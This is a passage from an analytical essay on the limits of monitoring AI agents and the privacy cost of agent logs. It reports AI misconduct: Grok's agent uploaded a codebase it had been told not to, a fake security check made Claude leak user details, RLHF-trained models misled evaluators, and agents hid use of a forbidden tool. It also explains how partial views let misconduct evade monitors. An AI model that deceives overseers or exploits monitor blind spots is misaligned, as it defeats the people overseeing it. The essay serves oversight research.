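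A bank could afford most of these sums, but longer runs can take much more time and money to review. One person would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read the research run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute and three words to every four tokens. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of credit on some 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each, which is more than the disputed hotel charge.

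Hiring more people does not fully solve the problem either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it depends on. Agents produce steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and users who must keep approving actions stop paying attention to what they approve. Even experienced programmers come to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. People who rely on automation also gradually lose the skill they would need to step in. The paper recommends deliberately pausing the agent's work, rotating reviewers and training people to recognise fatigue.

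This is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from people who use an agent while overseeing it, such as programmers approving their own assistant's actions. The bank's reviewers would only oversee, but they would still be looking for rare events. If one dispute in a hundred goes wrong, a reviewer who read whole runs for seven hours a day would finish 21 a day and come across a real problem about once a week. About one in seven flagged runs would be a real problem, so reading only those is a much better use of a reviewer's attention, but nobody would read the cases the monitor missed.

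When models do the reading, people still need to check their work. Pilditch and colleagues warn that a model acting as judge produces more text to interpret and can overstate its confidence. Several judges may also agree and all be wrong. Their tool therefore links each label to the part of the transcript behind it, so that a person can check the label. The volume of text is manageable for short runs, but for the longest runs people can only check samples of what a model has read.

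### Steps that leave no readable text

Some steps produce no written reasoning. Claude can skip it when a request is simple, and on some models Anthropic lets customers turn it off. Many of the bank's 40 steps are routine lookups, so a good number might have no reasoning trace.

Reasoning can also take a form other than words. Google notes that some of Gemini's reasoning content, such as image latents (sets of numbers that represent a picture), may have no text summary. Google may have other ways to inspect content without a summary, but a monitor that reads only text could not check it.

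The model's internal activations are also arrays of numbers. OpenAI may store some of them in encrypted form for up to 24 hours to avoid processing the same text twice. Even after decryption, researchers could extract some information from them but could not yet translate them into a full account of why the model acted. This limit is technical, but developers influence how much it matters by deciding how much a model should reason in text.

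### Infeasible for whom?

Monitoring can usefully be called complete if an overseer can check every recorded step that might reveal serious misconduct. The stricter standard of reading everything that happens in a run is infeasible for everyone, because nobody can fully interpret the model's activations or see all of the agent's effects on outside systems.

By that standard, the provider can do a lot, as OpenAI already does for Astra, but it cannot confirm what happened on the bank's or the hotel's systems.

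The bank can record and review its own side of every run at a tolerable cost, but it cannot buy the raw trace as a standard feature from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It could get one by replacing the proprietary model with one whose weights anyone can download, such as gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return that model's full trace, and notes that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for the time being. A bank that ran gpt-oss on its own machines could read everything the model wrote and record its activations too. It would probably have a less capable agent, and it still could not see inside the hotel's systems.

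When cardholders, outside evaluators and regulators can't see an agent's steps, it is mostly because they lack permission. Many of those steps are already in companies' records, but the companies have their own secrets and their customers' confidentiality to protect.

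## What private information do an agent's steps expose?

In the hotel case, the bank writes to the cardholder to say that it has refunded her £180. A stranger who found the letter would learn her name, her address and that she had a dispute with a hotel. The agent's log would reveal much more, because the agent reads many records to settle one small question and the log includes them all.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of research on privacy in agents, explains that a company could protect people by filtering a model's answers when the model only answered questions, but an agent can disclose private information before there is an answer to filter. It can do so when it writes database queries, receives rows of data, passes details to tools or saves notes. Even a query shows what the agent is looking for. Agents also often have broader permissions than any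 one task needs, and what they store in one session can appear in another, sometimes to a different user.

### The log of one refund

The table follows the invented case through seven of its 40 steps.

| Step | What happens | What the log gains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The agent requests her recent transactions | Three months of payments, including a divorce solicitor, a pharmacy and a trade union |
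| 8 | It looks up her earlier disputes | Two other hotel bills and a letter that mentions her separation |
| 14 | It queries the hotel's booking system | Her booking, the name of a second guest and the bank's access token |
| 21 | It drafts a refusal, then discards it | A sentence suggesting that she invented the cancellation |
| 27 | It consults the fraud-screening agent | Her fraud score and the signs behind it |
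| 36 | A clerk approves the refund | The clerk's name and the 11 seconds he spent on the page |
| 40 | The agent sends the letter | "We have refunded £180" |

Most of this information was irrelevant to the refund, and the second guest may never have dealt with the bank at all. The access token is also a security risk, because anyone who copies it can query the hotel's system as the bank until it expires. A harness can keep the token out of the text that the model sees, but not all harnesses do.

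The discarded draft contains a suspicion that the agent dropped, and someone who reads the log a year later may mistake it for the bank's opinion. The reasoning trace may also contain guesses that aren't in any record, for example that she is short of money because she is paying a solicitor. Such a guess may be wrong, and she can't correct it because she doesn't know it exists.

An agent may also send out more than its user realises. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Cereblab discovered that xAI's Grok coding agent uploaded the entire codebase it was working on, with its full history, to xAI's servers. The history included deleted files and any passwords a programmer had saved by mistake and then removed. When a user told the agent never to upload a file, it replied "OK" and uploaded the codebase anyway. xAI has since added settings to stop the upload and opt out of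 data retention.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

Bank staff have always read customers' transactions, and nobody expects a dispute team to work without them. Contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, explains why this is acceptable when other uses of the same records are not. It holds that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of its setting, rather than staying secret.

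The theory describes each flow by five features: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition on which the information is passed). In the bank's case, the hotel sends the bank details of the cardholder's booking on condition that the bank uses them to settle the dispute. If the bank's mortgage team received the same details, the flow would break the norm even though the information never left the bank.

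Contextual integrity is less helpful where people have no settled expectations. Few cardholders have a view on whether a model provider's safety staff may read their dispute files, because few know that the provider receives them. One could compare the provider to a courier, who should not open the parcel, or to the bank's own fraud team, whose job is to examine the files. The theory gives no basis for choosing between these comparisons, and much of the argument about monitoring depends on which one people accept.

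### What happens behind a clean answer

Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues (2026) used contextual integrity in *AgentSCOPE* to measure how often agents break privacy norms before they produce an output. They wrote 62 scenarios about an invented user, Emma, whose assistant can read her email, calendar, contacts and files. In one, Emma asks the assistant to tell her manager that she is ill. The assistant needs the manager's contact details, but its searches also bring up fertility appointments and emails about IVF, even if its message to the manager mentions neither.

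Their Privacy Flow Graph breaks a run into transfers of information. Emma instructs the agent, the agent queries a tool, the tool responds, and the agent sends a message to a recipient. The graph labels each transfer with the five features from contextual integrity. A language model judges whether the transfer was appropriate, using a list of the data that the task does and does not call for. Because the graph links the transfers, an evaluator can trace a leak in the final message back to an overbroad search or to a tool that returned too much.

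The researchers tested seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Depending on the model, 24 to 40% of scenarios ended with a leak in the final output, while about 82 to 94% involved at least one violation along the way. The paper doesn't report how many runs had a violation midway but would have passed a check of the output. For every model, though, the share must be at least about 42%, because at least 82% of runs had a violation midway and at most 40% leaked in the output.

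We can infer little about everyday use from these rates, because the researchers placed sensitive data where a careless agent would come across it. The rates also depend on the judge. A simple keyword search found midway violations in 53% of GPT-5's scenarios, while the language model found them in 82%. Many of the violations were not caused by the agent. Most arose because Emma included more information in her instructions than the task needed, or because a tool returned more than it should have.

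The IVF emails are in the log no matter who was at fault, but the remedy depends heavily on who was. If a calendar tool returns every entry for the day when the agent needs only the times of meetings, a more discreet model won't keep the appointments out of the log, but changing the tool to return less would.

### Protecting the run means reading it

*AgentPrivArena* tests whether a second model can stop leaks while an agent is working. Its agents use real email, calendar and chat software in a closed environment, with invented records. Five models each attempted 389 tasks under five conditions. One condition had no protection, and another added a general instruction to respect privacy. The other three each had the second model audit the agent with a different test: whether a fact identifies someone, whether the task needs it, or whether sharing it would be appropriate under contextual integrity.

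After the agent reads records, the auditor lists the information in them, noting where each item came from, whom it concerns and who is meant to receive it. When the agent tries to send something out, the auditor checks the contents against the list. It can let an item pass, replace it with a vaguer version or block it.

| Condition | Tasks with a leak | Average helpfulness (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
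| No protection | 46.8% | 2.60 |
| General privacy instruction | 43.0% | 2.64 |
| Audit for identifying information | 26.5% | 2.55 |
| Audit for unnecessary information | 19.7% | 2.59 |
| Audit by contextual integrity | 17.8% | 2.59 |

The audits cut leaks far more than the instruction did, with almost no average loss of helpfulness. Some individual results were bad, though. In one task, the auditor made so many details vague that the message no longer answered the question. The choice of test mattered much less when the researchers removed the auditor and put the same three tests into the agent's instructions. The leak rate then averaged 40.7%.

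AI judges decided what counted as a leak and how helpful each result was, and no human has checked their verdicts. The judges agreed least often under the contextual-integrity audit. The small gap between the two best audits is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The fall from 46.8% to 17.8% is much larger, although a bias shared by the judges could distort that too.

The contextual-integrity audit limits the private information that reaches the recipient of the agent's message, but it does little to keep that information out of the agent's log. The share of protected facts that reached the agent was 79.2% without protection and 74.2% with the audit. The auditor also has to see those facts, and it missed 29.5% of the ones the agent had read.

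The auditor's list is also a new sensitive record. In the hotel case, it might include the entry "cardholder, recently separated, from complaint letter". A thief would find the list easier to use than the raw log, because the auditor has already picked out the private facts.

Inspection is a smaller privacy problem when the inspector already holds the data. If the bank ran an auditor on its own machines, no other company would learn anything new. Buying the audit from a second provider would give another company the cardholder's file, which the audit is meant to protect.

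An auditor that checks only outgoing messages can also miss information that an agent leaks by opening web pages. *AgentPrivArena* assumes that only tools that write or send can leak. That holds in its closed environment but not on the open web, where opening a page sends a request to the page's owner. Hackaday describes how Ayush Paul exploited this with a site that showed Anthropic's Claude a fake security check. The check asked Claude to spell out its user's name by clicking on alphabetical links, and each click revealed one more letter to the site. Paul also got Claude to disclose the user's employer, and details such as a home town that could help someone answer security questions. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following links on external pages.

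### Conversations handed over in court

Courts can also compel a company to disclose stored records. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. The newspaper wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used its journalism. OpenAI objected that the order invaded its users' privacy. Those users were not parties to the case, and most of them presumably didn't expect a newspaper's lawyers to read their conversations.

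Removing names protects people less when the text describes their circumstances in detail. Without her name, the cardholder's log would still describe a woman with a particular solicitor, three disputed hotel bills and a recent separation, which might be enough for someone who knew her to identify her. The order covered chats by people who had chosen to use ChatGPT, whereas a bank's customer makes no such choice and may not know that a model provider has her records. A court can still demand those records if the provider has kept them, which is one reason retention policies are so contentious.

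Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have long warned that when companies collect records for one purpose, police or litigants may demand them in bulk for another. Agent logs make such demands more worthwhile, because one file combines records that an investigator would otherwise have to request from a bank, a hotel and an employer. A promise by the provider's safety team to use the logs only for safety would not bind a court. People may also stop asking an agent for help with an illness or a legal problem if they think a stranger could later read the exchange.

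### Secrets planted in two million prompts

In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, looked for disclosures that nobody had ordered or announced. From July to November 2026, he and his team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. The prompts contained canary tokens, which are fake secrets that alert their owner when somebody uses them. Some tokens were unique web addresses, and others were keys to empty accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

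UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that each secret went to one provider in a single request. If someone later opened the address or tried the key, Moore knew which request had leaked. He also sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers to see which led to a leak. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the team traced about 2,000 routes from customer to model. On some routes, a router passed the request to a marketplace where the cheapest seller won the work, and every company on the way could see the whole prompt. Several hundred routes ran through a system nobody could identify.

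At least three hosting providers showed signs of a break-in. Thieves took a couple of hundred AWS keys, tried some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's services. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* adds that the stolen test prompts had passed through the same systems as real customers' requests, and that the thieves had almost certainly copied those requests too.

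The provider had rejected some of the stolen prompts before they reached a model, so Moore concluded that somebody was copying requests as they arrived. Zero data retention doesn't protect against this, because the theft happens before the provider has anything to delete. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, quotes the warning that a privacy flag doesn't help "when the attacker is already inside".

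In other cases, companies appeared to ignore the privacy settings. Systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret addresses from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. The same thing happened with some American hosts that resold the laboratory's models. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes one address that someone in China opened 24 days after the request and several other devices opened later.

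An opened address shows that part of a prompt was kept longer or sent further than it should have been, but not that a person read the rest. Techno-Science also cautions that the study doesn't show that all providers disclose conversations. However, the method detects only secrets that somebody tries to use, so the number of leaks Moore detected is a minimum. A thief who copied the cardholder's file could read about a separation and a fraud score without setting off an alarm.

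OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts, acted on the findings within days. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that it removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the entry points for particular models), some only as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems, and it is adapting Moore's method for its own testing. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that endpoints must pass validation before they get the label back.

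ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* reports that several providers have since described what went wrong. At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts. An attacker broke into a server at Phala. Novita misrouted some requests to MiniMax, the model's developer, for more than five months. ENTER.CO identifies these as the three providers OpenRouter removed, but OpenRouter had not named them by 1 December.

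The incident at Together AI is the most relevant to monitoring, because the outsider could take only what the company had stored. Deleting the samples sooner would have prevented that loss. It would not have protected Phala's customers if the attacker was reading requests as the server processed them, or Novita's customers, whose prompts went to the wrong company.

Moore recommends running models on one's own infrastructure where possible, and otherwise dealing directly with a major provider. The bank in the example already deals directly with one, so it avoids the resellers. If it ran the model itself, it would remove the provider from the chain but would have to secure everything alone, which many organisations do badly. In The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026), the security company Intruder reports finding chat histories open to anyone on the internet, along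 with more than 90 exposed agent platforms in government, marketing, finance and other sectors. An attacker could have read those agents' instructions and changed what they did. Intruder, like Dragos, sells protection against such problems, but it gives a mundane explanation for them, which is that many of these tools don't require a login by default.

### The workers in the log

The clerk in the hotel case also has an interest in what happens to the log, which records that he approved the refund after 11 seconds. A month of logs would show how fast he works, how often he overrules the agent, when he takes breaks and which of his decisions turned out to be wrong. If an employee instructs an agent directly, as programmers do, the log would also contain her questions to the agent, including any she was embarrassed to ask a colleague.

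Trade unions already object to software that counts keystrokes or times calls. Agent logs can support the same kind of surveillance without anyone deciding to introduce it, because the employer already keeps them to check the agent. When a manager uses those logs to appraise a clerk, the information has a new recipient and a new purpose, in the terms of contextual integrity.

If Emma's employer supplied the assistant and kept its logs, the employer could learn about her IVF treatment even if the assistant's message to her manager said only that she was ill. The logs would contain her emails about the treatment.

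The bank needs to keep the clerk's approvals in the record, because an 11-second approval is the evidence that would reveal the inattention Mitchell and colleagues warn about. To protect the clerk, the bank could replace clerks' names with codes before its auditors see the approval times, and keep the key from line managers. But in a team of four, everyone would probably still know who approves refunds in 11 seconds.

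## What can an overseer still conclude from a partial view?

An overseer who sees only part of a run can try to compensate by examining that part more cleverly, and some simple mathematics shows how far this can succeed. Let τ be a trajectory and g the rule that turns it into what the overseer sees, O = g(τ). In an outcome-level check, g keeps only the end state. For the bank, g keeps the tool calls and either summarizes the reasoning trace or removes it.

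### Runs that look the same

Suppose one run is harmless, another is harmful, and g gives the same view of both. A monitor that works only from the view must treat them alike because it receives the same input each time. If it makes random choices, it will flag both runs with the same probability. In symbols, if g(τ₁) = g(τ₂), then m(g(τ₁)) = m(g(τ₂)) for any monitor m, however capable. The problem also arises outside AI. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes on checking software as it runs, describes observers who each see only some of the facts about an event, so different executions can look identical to them.

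In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) builds a theory of evaluation on this point. He groups inputs that an evaluator cannot tell apart, and proves that an extra monitor makes the evaluation more precise only if it distinguishes cases that none of the existing monitors can. Five models reading the same summary of the bank's case may correct one another's misreadings, but they can't recover a database query that the summary omits, whereas a log from the database could reveal it.

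The theory also covers an agent that controls part of its own record. If the overseer compares the channels, such an agent can hide only what the channels outside its control fail to reveal. However, the overseer cannot tell from a coarse view that it is coarse. Mahran notes that a pass from an inadequate evaluator looks exactly like a pass from an adequate one.

### Runs that look similar

Harmful runs usually look different from harmless ones at least some of the time, so an overseer needs to know how often. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing a signal cannot add information about what produced it. A summary of a log therefore cannot contain more information about misconduct than the log, and a monitor's verdict based on the summary cannot contain more than the summary. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026)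 applies a related idea to monitoring. Any use of a raw monitoring signal produces a "Blackwell garbling" of it, a version that someone could make from the signal alone by discarding parts or adding noise. An overseer can also use outside knowledge, such as a list of stolen passwords, but that knowledge should count as part of the view.

There is also a limit on how well any monitor can do with a given view. Its detection rate is the share of harmful runs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs it flags. The limit is:

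detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Here, one distribution covers the views of harmful runs, the other covers the views of harmless runs, and an event is a view belonging to some set. A monitor chooses a set of views to flag, so the share of harmful runs it flags can exceed the share of harmless runs it flags by at most this distance. The distance is 0 if both kinds of run produce every view with the same probability, and 1 if they have no views in common.

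An invented example shows how to calculate it. Suppose a view can show three things:

| What the view shows | Share of harmless runs | Share of harmful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 90% | 30% |
| A gap in the record | 9% | 10% |
| A broken rule | 1% | 60% |

A monitor that flags only broken rules catches 60% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, a difference of 59 percentage points. If it also flags gaps, it catches 70% and wrongly flags 10%, and the difference rises to 60 points. No other choice of what to flag gives a larger difference, so the total variation distance is 0.6.

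An overseer who wants to catch 90% of harmful runs must therefore accept a false-positive rate of at least 30%. With this view, the monitor would have to flag 70% of harmless runs, because it would need to flag every run with a gap or a broken rule and two-thirds of the runs that show nothing unusual.

The distance doesn't describe everything that matters about a view. Suppose the provider's safety signal to the bank reports gaps and broken rules under one label, "irregular". The distance is still 0.6, but the bank can no longer flag broken rules alone. The lowest useful false-positive rate therefore rises from 1% to 10%, which is a serious loss when harm is rare.

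The real distributions of what an overseer sees during ordinary conduct and during misconduct are unknown. Developers' comparisons of monitors with and without reasoning traces offer some evidence, but a monitor may perform badly because it makes poor use of a good view. The distance between the distributions can also shrink, because an agent with information about what its overseer sees can choose misconduct that looks ordinary.

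### Seeing a sample of the steps

One way to limit a view is to show the overseer a random sample of steps. Suppose each step has the same chance *s* of being in the sample, independently of the others, and *k* steps carry evidence of misconduct. The overseer misses each of those steps with probability 1 − *s*, and misses all of them with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*. The chance of seeing at least one is:

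1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

If an overseer sees a random 10% of an agent's steps (a rate chosen for illustration), the chance of seeing at least one step with evidence of misbehavior is 10% when there is one such step, 41% when there are five, and 88% when there are 20. Sampling is therefore good at catching an agent that misbehaves repeatedly and poor at catching one that does a single terrible thing. To have a 90% chance of seeing a lone incriminating step, the overseer would have to see 90% of all steps.

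The formula also assumes that each piece of evidence is recognisable by itself. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file at one step and sends its contents away, in disguised form, at another. If neither step looks wrong alone, the overseer must see both, and the chance of that is only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

Reading 10% of runs from start to finish would take about as much work as reading 10% of steps. It would give the overseer a 10% chance of seeing both halves of the theft, ten times the chance from sampling steps, but also only a 10% chance of catching the agent that left evidence in five places. The choice also affects privacy. With 40 steps to a run, a 10% sample of steps would include something from 98.5% of the bank's disputes. Sampling whole runs would expose far more about each chosen cardholder but nothing about the other 90%.

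Whichever method the overseer uses, the agent must not be able to predict the sample. If it knew which steps the overseer would read, it could misbehave during the others.

### Rare harm and other people's records

In another invented case, 100 of a million runs are harmful. A monitor with a wide view detects 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 90 harmful runs and raises 9,999 false alarms (1% of 999,900). Fewer than one in a hundred flagged runs is harmful, even though the monitor sounds accurate.

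By comparison, flagging broken rules with the narrower view in the table above catches 60% of harmful runs at the same false-positive rate. The last column shows the result if the overseer kept the narrower view but insisted on catching 90 harmful runs.

| | Wide view | Narrow view | Narrow view, set to catch 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs caught | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Harmful runs missed | 10 | 40 | 10 |
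| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 | 699,930 |
| False alarms per harmful run caught | 111 | 167 | 7,777 |

If a person reads every flagged run, each false alarm means a stranger reads about the hotel bills, illness or divorce of somebody who did nothing wrong. Hiding steps to protect privacy can therefore lead reviewers to read more private records, because they have to open many more cases to find the same amount of harm.

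In the first two columns, the wide and narrow views produce the same number of false alarms, but the narrow view misses more harm. The wide view therefore protects more people's privacy only if the overseer would otherwise have lowered the threshold for flagging, or uses the extra information to dismiss false alarms before a person reads them. The wide view also requires software to process more of everyone's records, and storing them adds the risks of theft and court orders. The case for the wide view is strongest when software does the first reading, nobody keeps the unflagged material, and reviewers see only as much of a flagged run as they need.

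A second automatic check could further reduce how much people have to read. If it also detected 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, it would cut the false alarms from 9,999 to about 100. It would also dismiss nine of the 90 harmful runs that the first monitor flagged. But two monitors with the same view tend to make the same mistakes, and if the first already makes the best possible use of that view, the second cannot improve the trade-off between detections and false alarms. A check on a different part of the trajectory is therefore more promising.

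An overseer can use the same figures to work out how likely harm is when a monitor raises no alarm. Before any monitoring, the chance that a given run is harmful is 1 in 10,000. If there is no alarm, it falls to about 1 in 99,000 with the wide view and 1 in 25,000 with the narrow one. These are averages over all kinds of harm, and the lack of an alarm is no evidence against misconduct that leaves no trace in the monitor's view.

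### When training rewards what the evaluator sees

During training, what an overseer sees can also change how the agent behaves. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and the developer trains the model to produce the kind those people prefer. If they see only part of each run, the training rewards runs that look good in that part.

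*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the consequences for an evaluator who sees a partial view of each run. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and judges the run by the value it would have if that belief were right. This is the run's apparent value, G_obs, and its true value is G. A policy is an agent's way of choosing actions. Its true score, J, is the average of G over the runs it produces. Ordinary RLHF maximises its apparent score, J_obs, which is the average of G_obs over those runs.

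An evaluator can make two kinds of error about a run. The overestimation error is G_obs − G when the run looks better than it is, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs when the run looks worse than it is, and zero otherwise. Lang and colleagues use the average errors to define two failures relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation occurs when a policy increases the overestimation error and has a higher apparent score.
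- Overjustification occurs when a policy reduces the underestimation error but has a lower true score.

In one example of deceptive inflation, an agent is installing software and can suppress error messages. The evaluator reads the log and sees no mention of one package. If the evaluator thinks the agent is unlikely to have hidden a failure, the agent learns during training to hide failures. The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require the agent to intend any deception.

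Overjustification is less familiar. In another installation task, the standard log shows no message when a package installs successfully, so a suspicious evaluator assumes the agent skipped the job. The agent learns to produce a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole supervision meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next week. A bank that distrusts every short progress note may similarly end up with an agent that spends its time writing long ones.

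Their main theorem covers cases where the policy that looks best to the overseer is not the one that is actually best. If the same events always produce the same view, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the one that is actually best.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best policy has a true score of 10 and an apparent score of 8, while its rival has a true score of 6 and an apparent score of 9. The evaluator undervalues the best policy by 2 and overvalues the rival by 3, a difference of 5. This difference can only arise if the evaluator overestimates the rival more than the best policy, underestimates it less, or both. For the rival to look better, the difference must also exceed the 4-point gap between their true scores.

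### How well do the assumptions hold?

The theorem assumes that the evaluator has a belief about the entire sequence of events and prefers the run with the higher expected value, more reliably as the difference grows. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people are less systematic, but regard the assumption as optimistic because they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. In a follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) call beliefs about whole sequences unrealistic and replace them with beliefs about a run's features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. This assumption is more plausible, but the follow-up is also theoretical.

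Not knowing the agent's policy also limits the evaluator. Nobody knows exactly how a proprietary agent behaves and how its surroundings work. An ideal reasoner who did could judge the agent's average performance without watching it, and the apparent and true scores would agree.

A developer might instead try to correct for what the evaluator cannot see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four toy settings with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while the corrected version found it in three, although the researchers attributed one success to luck. Correction can fail because a successful installation may produce the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. In that case, no amount of feedback can show the developer which behavior the evaluator would prefer.

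Experiments with people support the broader mechanism. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their work more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong work rose by 24.1 percentage points on the passages and 18.3 on the programs. These evaluators were short of time, whereas the theorem concerns steps an evaluator cannot see. Lack of time can have a similar effect, because evaluators also miss steps they have no time to read.

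In a closer test, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to answer questions by searching, and gave them access to a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers (*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*). The reward depended on the final result. Training raised each model's use of the forbidden tool from under 1% of cases to more than 99%. After training, the models also passed off the tool's output as the result of an ordinary search in 5 to 15% of cases.

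The paper says that training drove deception to nearly 100% on all its tasks, but its results from a role-playing task contradict this. There, the deception rate rose slightly for one model and fell for the other two, in one case from 69% to 31%. When an overseer has a partial view, an agent benefits from deception if a shortcut exists and the agent finds it, which isn't true of every task.

Li and colleagues then added a monitor that read the full trajectory and penalised the agent for deception. With a fixed monitor, two of the models still used the forbidden tool almost every time. When the researchers trained the monitor alongside the agent, and had a separate model check the monitor's reports of deception against the log, forbidden use fell to zero. Access to the full trajectory was therefore not enough unless the monitor could adapt as the agent changed. The method still depends on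 that access, which the bank doesn't have.

### Helpful assistants can hide things too

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows why an overseer would be mistaken to treat every narrowing of the view as a sign of bad intent. The paper studies a person and an AI assistant who want exactly the same outcome, although only the person knows at the start what that outcome is, and each may see things the other doesn't. The assistant interferes with observations if it takes an action that leaves the person less informed about the world than another action would, when both actions have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

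Even this perfectly loyal assistant sometimes has reason to interfere, for example to pass on what it knows. Suppose a person must choose from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work. If it can't speak to her, its best move is to remove the ones that won't work from the list. It doesn't need to do this if it can tell her which ones work.

Another reason is to learn what she wants. An assistant might present a false choice between two kinds of computer to find out which she prefers, and use the answer in later decisions. If the two can communicate freely, the assistant also doesn't need to do this.

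The remaining reason is human error, which can apply even when neither side has private information. Suppose one of two settings is better, by either 1 point or 7, and a person is more likely to choose correctly when the difference looks large. If she reads a full manual, she knows the exact difference, but if she reads a short summary, she knows only which setting is better and expects an average advantage of 4. Under the paper's model of human error, with its parameter set to 1, giving her less information slightly raises her average earnings, from about 3.86 points with the manual to 3.93 with the summary.

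The results depend heavily on how the paper models the person. Its only experiment uses a simulated shopper choosing among five products, and Emmons and colleagues call for tests with human subjects. They also doubt that free communication would solve the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. The experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Li and colleagues involve models that gain from misleading an evaluator, so they don't show that loyal assistants behave this way.

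According to the theory, interference leaves a person less certain, but she can still form accurate probabilities if she knows the assistant's policy. If she knows that it removes only the versions that won't work, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, but without knowing the rule, she can't tell what a missing version means. A reasoning summary would likewise be more useful to the bank if the provider explained what it always includes and what it leaves out, and let someone check that it follows those rules. Otherwise the bank can't tell whether a missing step was a routine lookup or the one it needed to see.

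## Must the model provider keep customers' records to catch misuse?

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's software can check a request as it passes through, but can't compare it with what the same customer sent last week, because the provider doesn't keep the text. ZDR hides little within a single run, since an agent's harness usually sends the earlier exchange along with each new request. For example, when the bank's agent asks to post a refund, the provider's filter can read most of the dispute. ZDR mainly hides connections between runs and between accounts.

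In June 2026, Anthropic decided it needed to see those connections for its most capable models and began keeping customers' records for 30 days. OpenAI responded in August with a design that leaves the records under the customer's control. By November, Anthropic had released a similar system.

### Twenty requests that look harmless

Suppose one in every 100,000 users is planning an attack, so the odds that a user is an attacker are 1 to 99,999. The user sends a request that is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from a legitimate user, perhaps a question about how a common login system handles expired passwords. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio, giving 2 to 99,999, which is still too low to justify blocking the request. After *n* such requests, the odds are 2^*n* to 99,999.

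| Requests considered together | Odds that the user is an attacker | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 99,999 | 0.002% |
| 7 | 128 to 99,999 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99,999 | 1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 99,999 (about 10 to 1) | 91% |

A filter that checks every request separately stays on the first row however many requests arrive.

The number of days a provider needs to store requests depends on how quickly the attacker sends them. If the attacker sends one a day, the provider needs 20 days to collect all 20, and a provider that deleted requests after a week would never have more than seven. An attacker who knew about a 30-day limit could send one request every three days. The provider would then have only ten at any time, and the probability would stay at about 1%. Doubling the storage to 60 days would defeat that attacker but not a slower one, and it would double the number of innocent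 people's records in storage.

The calculation assumes that requests are independent once we know whether the user is an attacker, so a legitimate user who has sent one suspicious request is no more likely than any other legitimate user to send a second. This is often false. Suppose 100 of the 99,999 legitimate users are security testers whose requests look exactly like an attacker's. A tester who sends one such request will probably send many, but however many a user sends, the probability that the user is the attacker can't rise above 1 in 101. To tell the attacker from the testers, the provider would need to know who the testers are, which their employers already know.

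If the requests were independent, the provider wouldn't need to store them. It could update the odds of misuse after each request, keep a single number for each account and delete the text. The number would never have to expire, so spacing out the requests would not help the attacker. The argument for keeping text is strongest when the requests depend on one another, for example when one asks for code that looks harmless but becomes dangerous when combined with code from another. Stored text also lets investigators find out why the software raised an alarm, and use improved software to search old traffic for attacks that nobody recognised at the time.

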